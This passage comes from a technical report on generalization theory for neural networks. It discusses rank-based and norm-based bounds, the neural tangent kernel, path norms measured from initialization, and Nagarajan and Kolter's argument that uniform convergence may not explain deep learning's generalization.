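There are reasons to expect training to produce such matrices. A network without activations multiplies its input by the product of its weight matrices. *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* builds on a theorem that the smallest possible sum of the squared Frobenius norms of $L$ factors with a given product is proportional to the sum of $s_i^{2/L}$, where $s_i$ are the singular values of the product. With ten layers the exponent is 0.2, so the second sum approximates the number of nonzero singular values. Weight decay penalizes the sum of squared norms, so in a deep linear network it favours a product of low rank. For networks with activations, similar results hold for the outputs of the layers under specific conditions. If the inputs to a layer span only $r$ dimensions, a weight matrix of rank $r$ can produce the same outputs on them,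 though not necessarily on new inputs outside that span.

The 2025 bounds combine parameter counting with norms. For an index $p$ between 0 and 2, and a fixed margin threshold, they limit the gap to order

$$\sqrt{\frac Ln\sum_{\ell=1}^L\Big(R\prod_j\|W_j\|_2\Big)^{\frac{2p}{p+2}}\Big(\sum_i\big(s_i/s_1\big)^p\Big)^{\frac2{p+2}}(2h)^{1+\frac p{p+2}}},$$

up to logarithms, where $s_1\ge s_2\ge\cdots$ are now the singular values of $W_\ell$. The bound holds for all $p$ at once, so one can choose the best $p$ for each layer after training.

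As $p$ approaches 0, the sum over singular values becomes the rank $r$ and the product of spectral norms drops out, so the number of examples needed is of order $hrL^2$. If the three square matrices in the example had rank 10, the value to compare with the table would be about 500, against 3,500 for parameter counting. Dividing 500 by 245 gives a gap bound of 2.0, still with constants and logarithms dropped. Bringing this bound below 1 would take about 250,000 examples.

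Intermediate values of $p$ suit matrices whose singular values are mostly small but not zero. At $p=0.5$, the bound raises the product of spectral norms to the power 0.2, which reduces the example's factor of 32 to 2. Another version replaces part of this product with the largest sizes the layers' outputs reach on the training data. The paper compares its result with another recent low-rank bound, which has fewer logarithms but contains a factor $C^L$, where $C$ is at least 11, so the factor is at least 14,641 for four layers.

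With the rank $r$ fixed and $p$ near 0, the rank-based bound still grows with width, though like $\sqrt h$ instead of $h$. The Frobenius bound doesn't grow with width if its norms stay fixed. However, with spectral norms of 1 and rank 10, each Frobenius norm can be $\sqrt{10}$, so peeling needs on the order of $L\cdot10^L$ examples. At 1,024 units, ignoring constants, peeling needs fewer examples than the rank-based bound for four layers (40,000 against 164,000) but more for five (500,000 against 256,000).

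For random full-rank matrices, the rank-based bound grows in proportion to $h$, just as the parameter-counting bound does. The sum over singular values is a fixed fraction of $h$, and the exponents of $h$ under the square root add up to $\frac2{p+2}+1+\frac p{p+2}=2$ for every $p$.

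## Measuring weights from their initial values

For a network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units, the norm-based bounds in the last section come to several hundred or more even before training. But an untrained network has almost no generalization gap. Its weights don't depend on the data, so with 10,000 examples Hoeffding's inequality keeps its training error within 0.014 of its true error, whatever its width. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Generalization in Deep Networks*, use this example to argue that a measure of complexity should account for the initial weights. The simplest such measure is the distance from initialization, a norm of the trained weights minus the initial ones. The initial weights are random but don't depend on the data, so a class centred on them still counts as fixed in advance.

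### Why a wide network moves little

Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, analyse a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs. Each output weight is $1/\sqrt h$ or $-1/\sqrt h$ with equal probability. Training changes only the hidden weights, which start as Gaussian random numbers with standard deviation $\nu$. All inputs have length 1.

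About half of the $h$ units are active for any input $x$. Moving an active unit's weight vector by a distance $t$ along $x$ changes the output by $t/\sqrt h$. The smallest total movement that raises the output by 1 moves each of the $h/2$ active units by $2/\sqrt h$. The Frobenius norm of this movement is $\sqrt{h/2}\cdot2/\sqrt h=\sqrt2$ at every width. With 262,144 units, each active unit moves by only 0.004.

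Because each unit moves so little, few units switch on or off. If none switches on the input $x$, the output is exactly linear in the change:

$$f(x)=f^0(x)+z(x)\cdot\Delta.$$

Here $f^0$ is the untrained network, $\Delta$ is the list of changes to all the hidden weights, and $z(x)$ is the gradient of the output with respect to those weights at the start of training.

Fitting $n$ labels takes more movement than changing one output. Suppose $\nu$ is so small that the initial outputs are negligible. Let $Z$ be the matrix whose columns are the gradients $z(x_1),\dots,z(x_n)$, and let $y$ be the list of labels. A change $\Delta$ fits the data if $Z^\top\Delta=y$. The shortest solution is $\Delta=ZH^{-1}y$ with $H=Z^\top Z$, and its squared length is

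$$y^\top H^{-1}Z^\top Z\,H^{-1}y=y^\top H^{-1}y.$$

In the linear approximation, gradient descent on the squared error finds this solution because every step adds a combination of the columns of $Z$ to the weights, and only one such combination fits all the labels.

The entry of $H$ for examples $i$ and $j$ is $x_i\cdot x_j$ times the share of units that are on for both inputs. As $h$ grows, this share settles at the probability that a random unit is on for both, and $H$ approaches a fixed matrix with entries

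$$H_{ij}=x_i\cdot x_j\;\frac{\pi-\arccos(x_i\cdot x_j)}{2\pi}.$$

The neural tangent kernel is the function that assigns $z(x)\cdot z(x')$ to a pair of inputs $x$ and $x'$. The limit of $H$ depends only on the training inputs, so the distance $\sqrt{y^\top H^{-1}y}$ depends on the data but not on the width.

For example, if two inputs have $x_1\cdot x_2=0.9$, the diagonal entries of $H$ are 0.5 and the others are 0.385. If both labels are $+1$, the weights have to move a distance of 1.5. If the labels are $+1$ and $-1$, they have to move 4.2, because the changes that raise one output also raise the other. Labels that vary smoothly from input to input therefore need less movement than random ones.

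The same matrix determines how fast the network trains. An eigenvector of $H$ is a pattern of errors that $H$ only multiplies by a number, its eigenvalue $\lambda$. With learning rate $\eta$, each step multiplies that part of the error by $1-\eta\lambda$. In the example, the eigenvalues are 0.885 for equal labels and 0.115 for opposite ones, so the network learns opposite labels about eight times more slowly. Arora and colleagues computed $H$ for pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The true labels lay mostly along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues, while random labels were spread almost evenly across the eigenvectors, which explains why networks take longer to fit random labels.

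### A bound from the tangent kernel

We can turn the distance into a bound by considering all networks whose hidden weights are within a total distance $B$ of their initial values, with each unit's weights within $\rho$ of their initial values.

1. If no unit switches, the network is $f^0$ plus a linear function of $\Delta$. The fixed part averages to zero against random signs. In the linear part, the gradients take the place of the inputs, and their squared length is about $\tfrac12$. The bound for linear predictors gives a complexity of about $B/\sqrt{2n}$.
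2. A unit can switch on $x$ only if $w_j^0\cdot x$ lies between $-\rho$ and $\rho$, where $w_j^0$ is its initial weight vector. This number is Gaussian with standard deviation $\nu$, so on average a share of at most $0.8\rho/\nu$ of the units can switch. Each one makes the linear formula wrong by at most $\rho/\sqrt h$, for a total error of at most about $0.8\rho^2\sqrt h/\nu$.
3. This error contains $\sqrt h$, but $\rho$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt h$ as the network gets wider. The total error therefore shrinks too.

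Now set $B=\sqrt{y^\top H^{-1}y}$ and double the complexity. The network fits its training data, so the bound on the gap is also a bound on the true error:

$$E(f)\le\sqrt{\frac{2\,y^\top H^{-1}y}{n}}+\text{a term of order }\sqrt{\frac{\ln(n/\lambda_0\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\lambda_0$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $H$. It is positive as long as no two training inputs are parallel.

Unlike the bounds in the previous sections, this one can be evaluated before training. If the labels are a linear function $\beta\cdot x$ with $\|\beta\|=1$, Arora and colleagues show that the weights have to move a distance of at most 3 from their initial values, so for 10,000 examples the main term is at most 0.042. If the labels are coin flips, the bound is vacuous, as it has to be. The eigenvalues of $H$ average $\tfrac12$, so their reciprocals average at least 2. This makes $y^\top H^{-1}y$ at least $2n$ on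 average, and the main term about 2 or more. When the researchers replaced a growing share of true labels with random ones, the main term rose and nearly matched the trend in test error.

The conditions are far from those of ordinary training. The initial standard deviation $\nu$ must be at most of order $\lambda_0\delta/n$, and the width must be at least $\nu^{-2}$ times an unspecified polynomial in $n$, $1/\lambda_0$ and $1/\delta$. The proof builds on a theorem that guarantees zero training loss, and that theorem alone requires a width of at least order $n^6$, or $10^{24}$ units for 10,000 examples. The learning rate must be at most of order $\lambda_0/n^2$, so training on 10,000 examples would take about five billion steps or more, ignoring constants.

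These conditions also keep the gradients $z(x)$ almost constant, so the network behaves like a linear predictor with fixed random features. In practice, training often changes the features.

### Following the gradients through training

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel*, let the gradients change. They study gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, run for a time $T$. Write $\ell_t(z)$ for the loss on example $z$ at time $t$. Their loss path kernel multiplies the loss gradients of two examples and adds up the products over the whole of training:

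$$K_T(z,z')=\int_0^T\nabla\ell_t(z)\cdot\nabla\ell_t(z')\,dt.$$

At any moment the weights move along the average negative gradient of the training losses. The loss on any example $z$ therefore changes at the rate $-\frac1n\sum_i\nabla\ell_t(z)\cdot\nabla\ell_t(z_i)$. Integrating shows that the final loss on $z$ is its initial loss minus $\frac1n\sum_iK_T(z,z_i)$, so the trained network's loss is a linear predictor in the features of this kernel. The squared norm of that predictor equals the drop in average training loss, $\hat\ell_0-\hat\ell_T$. The standard Rademacher bound for kernels then leads to a main term of

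$$\Gamma=\frac2n\sqrt{\hat\ell_0-\hat\ell_T}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^n\int_0^T\|\nabla\ell_t(z_i)\|^2\,dt}.$$

If training converges quickly, the gradients soon become small and $\Gamma$ stops growing. For regression with a fixed kernel, the result reduces to a bound with the same factor $\sqrt{y^\top H^{-1}y}$ as before.

The kernel depends on the training set, which complicates the bound. Chen and colleagues handle this by showing that replacing one example changes the final weights by an amount of order $1/n$, so different samples produce similar kernels. For losses that are nonconvex in the weights, the difference can grow exponentially with training time. The full bound therefore has an extra term, which for long training is of order $\sqrt{T/n}$ and doesn't shrink if $T$ grows in proportion to $n$. The theorem also assumes that the loss is a smooth function of the weights, which rules out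 ReLUs.

They trained a network with 400 smooth hidden units on 4,000 CIFAR-10 images of cats and dogs. $\Gamma$ followed the measured gap during training and rose when they added wrong labels. For the same trained network, the 2017 covering bound of Bartlett and colleagues was 12,557. However, these comparisons leave out the extra term, which can be about as large as $\Gamma$. The bound can also depend on width through the size of the gradients.

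### Measured distances

The theory of very wide networks predicts that the distance from initialization doesn't grow with width. Nagarajan and Kolter tested this on ordinary networks with four hidden layers, trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. In one experiment they trained until at least 99% of the MNIST images had a margin of 10 or more. The distance stayed about constant or fell as the layers got wider, with at most a slight, logarithmic rise at very large widths. The distance increased with label noise and with more training data, an effect the next section covers.

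These findings cover deeper networks than the kernel theorem does, at realistic widths, but not every run reached zero training error. Some runs, including those with noisy labels, stopped when the loss had fallen to about a tenth of its initial value.

The PAC-Bayes bound from the last section contains $\sqrt h$ times a Frobenius norm that also grows like $\sqrt h$. Centring the prior on the initial weights replaces that norm with the distance from the initial weights, which removes one factor of $\sqrt h$ but leaves the one from the noise.

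For networks without activations, Nagarajan and Kolter prove a bound with no width. Suppose all the weights together move a distance of at most $r$. Each layer then stretches a vector by at most the spectral norm of its initial matrix plus $r$, and the initial spectral norms don't grow with width when all layers widen together. The complexity is of order

$$\frac{L\,c^L(r+1)^LR}{\sqrt n},$$

up to logarithms, for a factor $c$ that is constant up to logarithms. They couldn't extend this to ReLUs, and Nagarajan later listed the extension as an open question in the thesis. If it fails, another possibility is that training reaches only a small part of the ball of radius $r$.

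### Limits on each unit

In their 2018 paper on over-parametrization, Neyshabur and colleagues studied networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs and measured two numbers for each hidden unit. The unit capacity $\beta_j=\|w_j-w_j^0\|$ is the distance its input weights moved from their initial values, and the unit impact $\alpha_j$ is the size of its output weights, or $|u_j|$ for a single output. The impact shrank faster than $1/\sqrt h$ as the network got wider, so the norm of the full vector of output weights fell.

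They then fixed a limit on each of these numbers and bounded the complexity of the resulting class. For one output, and with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ standing for the lists of limits, the bound as Lei and Xie restate it is

$$\hat{\mathcal R}_S\le\frac{2(\sqrt2+2)}{\sqrt n}\,\|\alpha\|\Big(\|\beta\|\,R+\sqrt{\tfrac1n\textstyle\sum_i\|W^0x_i\|^2}\Big),$$

where $W^0$ is the initial hidden matrix. The number of units doesn't appear explicitly. But there are $2h$ limits, and all of them have to be fixed before anyone sees the data.

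One can again prove the bound for a series of limits, but even two options for each unit give $2^h$ combinations. The logarithm of $2^h$ is proportional to $h$, so the union bound adds a term of order $\sqrt{h/n}$ to the bound on the gap. With constants dropped, this term for the 13,007 images of the digits 1 and 7 is 1 at 13,007 units and 4.5 at 262,144. In the 2018 measurements, the total bound still fell as the width increased to 32,768 units, so the other terms must have shrunk by more than this one grew.

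### Why the reference point matters

Moving the centre of a class of linear predictors doesn't change its complexity, because the centre is one fixed function whose correlation with random signs averages to zero. With a hidden layer, however, the proof for the ordinary path norm no longer works. That proof writes $\varphi(w_j\cdot x)$ as $\|w_j\|$ times a unit with weights of length 1, but $\|\Delta_j\|$ can't be factored out of $\varphi\big((w_j^0+\Delta_j)\cdot x\big)$ this way. Each unit also has its own starting point, so a single best unit can't replace all $h$ of them.

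Magen and Shamir (2023) show how much the centre can matter in *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks*. They consider functions $f(Wx)$, where $f$ is a fixed 1-Lipschitz function that may combine all $h$ entries of $Wx$. The matrix $W$ can be anywhere within Frobenius distance 1 of a reference matrix $W^0$, and each input $x$ has length at most 1. For every $m$, some class of this kind shatters $m$ points with a margin of up to $\tfrac14$, with only $2m$ units, input dimension $m+1$ and a $W^0$ of small spectral norm.

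A simple version of the construction for a margin of 0.1 goes as follows.

1. Input $x_i$ has the entry $1/\sqrt2$ in position $i$ and in the last position, and zeros elsewhere. The matrix $W^0$ copies the first $m$ entries, multiplied by $0.2\sqrt2$, to the first $m$ units. These units now identify the input.
2. Give each of the $2^m$ labellings a code, which is a vector of length at most 1 with $m$ entries. There is room for $2^m$ codes at distances of at least $\tfrac12$ from one another. This follows from comparing volumes, since it takes at least $2^m$ balls of radius $\tfrac12$ to cover a ball of radius 1.
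3. To produce a labelling, write its code into the last column of $W$, in the rows of the other $m$ units. This moves $W$ by at most 1. Every input has the same last entry, so these units now carry the code.
4. Let $f$ read the code and the input's identity and output $0.1$ or $-0.1$ accordingly. Two outputs of $W$ that require different values are at least 0.28 apart, so $f$ never has to be steeper than 1.

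Any bound for such classes must therefore depend on size. This result relies on the function $f$ containing a table of all the labellings. The theorem doesn't apply to ordinary ReLU layers, in which each unit acts separately.

If $W^0$ is zero, a size-independent bound does exist for any Lipschitz $f$, but it is enormous. A matrix with Frobenius norm $B$ has at most $B^2/\varepsilon^2$ singular values above $\varepsilon$, and dropping the others changes $Wx$ by at most $\varepsilon$. What remains is a Lipschitz function of $B^2/\varepsilon^2$ numbers. To approximate all such functions, one needs a grid whose size is exponential in the count of those numbers. For a function with Lipschitz constant $\ell$, Magen and Shamir show that

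$$n\ge\Big(\frac{\ell B}{\varepsilon}\Big)^{c\,\ell^2B^2/\varepsilon^2}$$

examples are enough to bring the complexity down to $\varepsilon$, for some constant $c$. They also construct classes that shatter a number of points exponential in $\ell^2B^2/\varepsilon^2$, so the exponential growth is real. For $\ell=B=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, with constants dropped, $e^{100}$ is about $10^{43}$, while linear predictors need on the order of 100 examples.

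The same theorem covers deep networks, because the layers after the first together form one Lipschitz function. The resulting bound contains neither width nor depth. Its only norms are the first layer's Frobenius norm and the later layers' spectral norms, which are multiplied together, and its values are far too large to use.

A class without uniform convergence can still be learnable. Magen and Shamir give a second construction in which $f$ is a convex loss. The class again shatters any number of points, so the gap can stay large for some $W$ no matter how much data there is. But stochastic gradient descent, which uses one example at a time, finds a $W$ whose expected loss is within $B\ell/\sqrt n$ of the best in the class.

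For networks with one hidden layer and an activation that acts on each unit separately, they do obtain a size-independent bound around a nonzero $W^0$. The activation must be zero at zero, have Lipschitz constant $\ell$, and be smooth, meaning that its slope has some Lipschitz constant $\mu$. Let $a$ limit the length of the output weights, $B$ the distance from $W^0$, and $B_0$ the spectral norm of $W^0$. Up to logarithms that don't involve the width, the complexity is then at most of order

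$$\frac{1+aR\big(\ell B_0+(\mu+\ell)B(1+B_0R)\big)}{\sqrt n}.$$

ReLUs have no finite $\mu$, and Magen and Shamir don't know whether smoothness is necessary. An earlier bound by Daniely and Granot didn't require smoothness but grew with the logarithms of the width and the input dimension. The dependence on $B_0$ is unavoidable in general, since the class contains linear predictors of length $aB_0$ when the activation is the identity. For a layer much wider than its input, $B_0$ grows like $\sqrt h$ under Kaiming initialization.

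### The path norm from initialization

Lei and Xie (2026) prove a bound for every Lipschitz activation, including the ReLU, with only a logarithm of the width. Instead of the Frobenius distance, they use a path norm measured from the initial weights:

$$\kappa=\sum_{j=1}^h|u_j|\,\|w_j-w_j^0\|.$$

Like the ordinary path norm, $\kappa$ is at most the corresponding product of norms, $\|u\|\,\|W-W^0\|_F$. It can be much smaller if the units whose incoming weights moved most have small output weights. Output weights are still measured from zero because their distance from initialization is close to their norm.

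Let the class have $\|u\|\le a$, $\|W-W^0\|_F\le B$ and a largest path norm of $\kappa$. For one output and an activation with Lipschitz constant 1, the bound is at most

$$\hat{\mathcal R}_S\le\frac an\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\varphi(w_j^0\cdot x_i)^2}+\frac{\kappa R}{\sqrt n}\big(2+\sqrt5+c_h\big),$$

where $c_h$ grows like $\sqrt{\ln h}$. (Lei and Xie multiply $c_h$ by a smaller factor computed from the inputs.) The proof separates units that moved a little from units that moved a lot.

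1. Write the network as the sum of two parts. One uses the initial hidden weights, and the other contains the changes $u_j\big(\varphi(w_j\cdot x)-\varphi(w_j^0\cdot x)\big)$. With fixed hidden weights, the network is a linear predictor with $u$ as its weight vector, and the linear bound gives the first term.
2. Take the units that moved at most some distance $t$. Each of the $h$ units can correlate with the signs in its own way, so these units contribute up to $\sqrt{5h}\,t\,aR/\sqrt n$. The choice $t=\kappa/(a\sqrt h)$ cancels the $\sqrt h$ and leaves $\sqrt5\,\kappa R/\sqrt n$.
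3. For units that moved more than $t$, divide each change by the distance moved. The sum over units is then at most $\kappa$ times the largest of these ratios, much as in the proof for the ordinary path norm.
4. Sort the distances into shells, from $t$ to $2t$, from $2t$ to $4t$ and so on up to $B$. Within a shell the distance varies by at most a factor of 2, so one can replace it with the inner radius and apply the contraction lemma. Each shell of each unit then has complexity at most $2R/\sqrt n$.
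5. With $k$ shells, $h$ starting points and two signs, there are $2hk$ such classes. Taking the best function from any of them adds a term proportional to $\sqrt{\ln(2hk)}$, which is the source of $c_h$.

Without the separation in steps 2 and 3, the ratios in step 3 would require infinitely many shells, with radii going down to zero. If $\kappa=aB$, $c_h$ is 7.8 at width 64 and 11.5 at width 262,144, so multiplying the width by 4,096 raises the factor in parentheses by only about 30%.

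For ReLUs, Lei and Xie also prove a lower bound. Let $r_0$ be the length of the shortest initial weight vector. If $B\ge r_0$, the class contains networks in which that unit has any weight vector of length up to $B-r_0$ and all the other units have output weights of zero. A single ReLU unit has at least half the complexity of a linear predictor, and for inputs of length $R$ the result is

$$\hat{\mathcal R}_S\ge\frac{a(B-r_0)R}{4\sqrt{2n}}+\frac{a}{2\sqrt2\,n}\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\varphi(w_j^0\cdot x_i)^2}.$$

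The abstract describes the upper and lower bounds as matching up to a constant factor, but the discussion of the theorem describes them as matching up to a logarithm. The formulas support the logarithmic gap, because when $B$ is much larger than $r_0$, the ratio of the upper bound's path-norm term to its counterpart in the lower bound grows with width, from about 68 at 64 units to 89 at 262,144.

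The condition on $B$ also restricts which networks the lower bound covers. Under Kaiming initialization with 1,024 inputs, $r_0$ is about 1.3, so the part of the bound that depends on distance doesn't apply to networks whose weights moved less than that in total. The class limits only $\|u\|$ and the Frobenius distance, so the theorem doesn't show that the bound is tight when $\kappa$ is much smaller than $aB$.

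To apply the bound to a trained network, Lei and Xie round $\|u\|$, the Frobenius distance and $\kappa$ up to the next whole number. Allowing for all possible values of these three numbers adds only a small logarithmic term to the bound. Neyshabur and colleagues had to do this for $2h$ numbers, which produced the $\sqrt{h/n}$ term that Lei and Xie avoid.

### Values below 1 for wide networks

The experiments cover two binary classification tasks. The first uses the 13,007 MNIST images of 1s and 7s described earlier, with widths from $2^6$ to $2^{18}$. The second uses 5,000 airplane and 5,000 automobile images from CIFAR-10, with widths up to $2^{17}$. Lei and Xie trained both layers by stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.001. They stopped when the training error was below 0.1, or after 20 passes through the MNIST images or 50 through the CIFAR-10 images. They repeated each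 run with five random seeds.

With all constants included, only their bound on the gap stayed below 1 at every width on both tasks. It also changed little with width. The widest MNIST network has about 270 million parameters, more than 20,000 for each training image.

A bound below 1 implies that $\kappa$, the path norm measured from initialization, was small. The term with $2+\sqrt5$ alone makes the bound for the MNIST task at least $2(\kappa+1)\cdot4.24/\sqrt{13{,}007}$, so $\kappa$ must have been below about 12.5 at every width. By contrast, the ordinary path norm at 262,144 units is about 817 before training starts.

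Lei and Xie write that under Kaiming initialization, the main factor in the term for the initial weights doesn't increase with width. That is true if the hidden weights have a variance proportional to $1/h$, but with the more common variance of $2/d$, the term grows like $\sqrt{h/d}$. If $\|u\|$ stays near $\sqrt2$, the term adds 0.01 to the bound on the gap at 64 hidden units and 0.68 at 262,144. The lower bound contains the same term, so a better proof couldn't remove this growth for the class they consider. A narrower class, with output weights also limited to a small distance from their initial values, might avoid it.

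A bound just below 1 is also weak for these tasks. Always answering "1" on the MNIST task is wrong for only 48% of the images, so a bound on the error rate has to be below 0.48 to improve on that. The reported values bound only the gap, so a bound on the error rate must also include the training loss, which here penalizes every margin below 1. Training until the error is below 0.1 doesn't ensure margins of at least 1. For inputs of length 1, moving the hidden weights changes the outputs by at most $\kappa$, so larger margins need either a larger $\kappa$ or larger changes to the output weights.

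Training was also short. The weights can keep moving under the cross-entropy loss that Lei and Xie used even after the network classifies every training image correctly, so longer training would probably raise $\kappa$. Telling 1s from 7s is one of the easier MNIST tasks, and harder tasks or noisy labels would require more movement. The theorem covers only one hidden layer, and Lei and Xie leave deeper and convolutional networks as open problems.

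## Whether any uniform convergence bound can explain generalization

Measuring weights from their initial values keeps some bounds from growing much with width. But networks move further from their initial weights when trained on more data, so a bound that contains this distance may not shrink as the number of training examples $n$ grows, although the actual gap between training and test error does. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) shows that some bounds even grow with $n$. It then constructs learning problems in which the usual kind of uniform convergence bound must be close to 1, even for a class that contains only accurate functions.

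### Five requirements

Nagarajan and Kolter list five properties that a bound needs if it is to explain why large networks generalize.

1. Its value is small, ideally below 1.
2. It depends on width and depth as the real gap does, for example by falling as the network gets wider.
3. It applies to the network that stochastic gradient descent produces, with no later changes to the network and no explicit penalty on the weights.
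4. It rises with the share of training labels that are random.
5. It falls with more training data as fast as the real gap does.

They knew of no bound that met even the first four together. Bounds with small values mostly applied to compressed or randomized networks.

Parameter counting roughly meets the fifth requirement, because $\sqrt{p/n}$ falls like $n^{-0.5}$. Norm-based bounds may not meet it. Nearly every bound has $\sqrt n$ in its denominator, but the norms in the numerators of norm-based bounds come from training and can change with $n$.

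### Bounds that grow with the data

To test the fifth requirement, Nagarajan and Kolter trained networks of depth 5 and width 1,024 on MNIST samples of different sizes. They used a batch size of 1 and stopped when 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10. The test error fell like $n^{-0.43}$. The distance from initialization grew at least like $n^{0.4}$, and the product of the spectral norms grew roughly like $n$. The spectral covering bound and the PAC-Bayes bound from 2017, which contain both quantities, grew at least like $n^{0.68}$. At these rates, ten times as much data lowers the test error by a factor of 2.7 and raises the bounds by a factor of at least 4.8.

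The bounds still grew like $n^{0.48}$ when the margin threshold was raised to the median training margin, which counts half of the training examples as errors. Moving the centre of the class doesn't help either. Two networks trained from the same initial weights on independent samples also ended up further apart as $n$ grew, so no fixed centre can stay close to both. Yet every network on the straight line between them had the same test error, so networks with distant weights can be equally accurate.

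The results depend on batch size and depth. With a batch size of 32, the bounds fell like $n^{-0.23}$, still slower than the test error's $n^{-0.44}$. At a fixed 16,384 examples, smaller batches slightly lowered the test error but raised the bounds by about two orders of magnitude, perhaps because noisier steps move the weights further. The bounds also scaled better with $n$ for shallower networks. With one hidden layer of 50,000 units and the $\sqrt{h/n}$ term of the 2018 bound left out, the bounds were almost constant, falling at best like $n^{-0.066}$, while the test error fell like $n^{-0.35}$.

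### Comparing many measures at once

The sample-size test varies only one setting and covers only a few bounds. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) compared more than 40 complexity measures, taken from both theoretical bounds and experiments. They trained over 10,000 convolutional networks, systematically varying common training settings, and checked how well each measure tracked generalization. Some measures failed in surprising ways, while others looked promising.

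*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) criticizes that comparison for using averages, because a measure can have a good average and still fail badly under particular conditions. It uses 1.6 million comparisons to evaluate 24 measures derived from the earlier ones. Every measure had at least one set of conditions under which it always predicted the wrong direction of change. None was robust across both CIFAR-10 and SVHN, although some were fairly reliable in 90% of the conditions on SVHN alone. *Position* (2025) also argues that many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile.

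These experiments count against particular measures, but they don't rule out a better norm, or a smaller class, for which uniform convergence works.

### The smallest class a bound could use

Nagarajan and Kolter address this possibility by making the class as small as it can usefully be. Write $f_T$ for the function that training returns on a training set $T$. Choose a collection $\mathcal S$ of training sets that has probability at least $1-\delta$, and let the class contain only the functions $f_T$ with $T$ in $\mathcal S$. The tightest algorithm-dependent uniform convergence bound is the smallest value that

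$$\sup_{S,T\in\mathcal S}\big|E(f_T)-\hat E_S(f_T)\big|$$

can have for any choice of $\mathcal S$, where $\hat E_S$ is the error on the sample $S$. A norm limit is a way of approximating this class from outside, so no choice of norm can lead to a smaller bound.

The sample $S$ used to measure the error may differ from the sample $T$ used to produce the function. A uniform convergence bound can exclude unlucky samples with a total probability of up to $\delta$, but it must exclude the same samples for every function. If each function has its own bad sample, and those samples are otherwise ordinary, excluding them all would remove more than the allowed probability $\delta$.

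In Magen and Shamir's convex problem, uniform convergence fails over a whole ball of weights. Here the class contains only the hypotheses that one training method returns on typical data from one distribution.

### A linear classifier with a million noise dimensions

The first example is a linear classifier. Each input has a signal part $x_1=2yu$, where $y$ is the label and $u$ is a fixed vector of length $1/\sqrt n$. It also has a noise part $x_2$ with $m$ independent Gaussian entries of variance $32/m$, so the squared length of $x_2$ is about 32. The weights start at zero, and training adds $y_ix_i$ to them for each of the $n$ training examples. This gives signal weights $w_1=2nu$ and noise weights $w_2=\sum_i y_ix_{2,i}$, and the output is $w_1\cdot x_1+w_2\cdot x_2$. Here $n=1{,}000$ and $m=10^6$.

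1. **Signal.** On every example, the signal part adds $2nu\cdot2u=4$ to the margin.
2. **New data.** The noise weights have squared length of about $32n$. Their product with a new noise vector has mean zero and variance $32n\cdot32/m\approx1.02$. The margin on new data is therefore 4 plus noise with a standard deviation of about 1, and about 4 in 100,000 test points are wrong.
3. **Training data.** The noise weights contain the noise of each training example, which adds its squared length, about 32, to that example's margin. Training margins are about 36, so the training error is zero.
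4. **Negated noise.** Make a second sample $S'$ from the training set $S$ by changing the sign of every noise vector and keeping the signals and labels. The margins are now about $4-32=-28$, so $f_S$ gets every example in $S'$ wrong.
5. **Equal probability.** Gaussian noise is symmetric, so $S'$ has exactly the same distribution as $S$. If $\mathcal S$ has probability 0.95, then it contains $S$ in 95% of draws and $S'$ in 95% of draws. It therefore contains both in at least 90%.
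6. **The bound.** For such a draw, $f_S$ is in the class and $S'$ is in the collection. The true error of $f_S$ is about 0.00004 and its error on $S'$ is 1, so the bound is at least 0.99996.

The argument works for any collection with probability above one half. It also covers bounds that give each function its own value, such as those that contain the norm of the trained weights. (The general theorem has cautious constants and would need more than ten million noise dimensions for these values, but the direct calculation shows that a million are enough.)

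The standard bound for linear predictors fails here in the same way as the bounds on MNIST. The weight vector has length $6\sqrt n$ and the inputs have length about 5.7. With a margin threshold of 33, the bound on the gap is about 2.1 for every $n$, because the growth of the weights cancels the $\sqrt n$ in the bound's denominator.

Adding noise dimensions has much the same effect as adding width. With 100,000 of them, the true error is about 11% and the tightest bound is at least 0.89. With a million, the true error falls to 0.004% and the bound rises to almost 1. In this simple version, the true error rises with $n$ if $m$ stays fixed, because more examples add more noise to the weights. Nagarajan and Kolter describe a variant in which the classifier has to estimate the signal direction, so more data lowers the error as long as there are enough noise dimensions.

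### Two spheres

The second example is closer to ordinary training. The inputs have 1,000 dimensions and no separate noise part. One class lies on a sphere of radius 1 and the other on a sphere of radius 1.1. Nagarajan and Kolter trained a network with one hidden layer of 100,000 ReLUs on 4,096 to 65,536 examples, with a batch size of 64. They again required a margin of 10 on 99% of the training examples. The test error fell like $n^{-0.5}$.

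To make the bad sample, they moved each training point straight out or in to the other sphere and changed its label. The new sample has the same distribution as the training set, but the network misclassified every point in it, even with about 60,000 points. Pictures of the decision boundary showed that this happens because the boundary bends so far near a training point that the nearest point of the other sphere falls on the wrong side. Around random test points, the boundary mostly runs between the spheres.

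They conjecture from this that training finds functions that are simple on a large scale but have many tiny irregularities that depend on the training sample. These irregularities hardly affect the test error, but they are enough to make uniform convergence fail.

The experiment doesn't show that this happens on every task. When the outer sphere had radius 2, the network classified both the test data and the modified training set perfectly, so the argument no longer worked. The network also has to be large relative to the training set, because with too many examples it gets fewer of the modified points wrong. There is a full proof for an infinitely wide network with exponential units and fixed hidden weights, and it requires the number of noise dimensions to grow only like $\ln n$.

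### One-sided bounds

The definition of uniform convergence at the start of this report limits only how far the true error can exceed the training error. In the linear example, the training error far exceeds the true error, because an accurate function does badly on one particular sample. Bartlett and Long (2020), in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation*, object that such a sample underestimates the function's accuracy. Guaranteeing good performance only requires showing that bad functions rarely do well on the training set. Nagarajan and Kolter also state that their result applies only to two-sided bounds.

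The linear example has a good one-sided bound. Every typical $f_S$ has a true error of about 0.00004, so its true error can't exceed its error on any sample by more than that. But this bound doesn't explain generalization, because stating it requires already knowing that all the functions are accurate. Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020) make this point in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* for any method whose error approaches the best possible.

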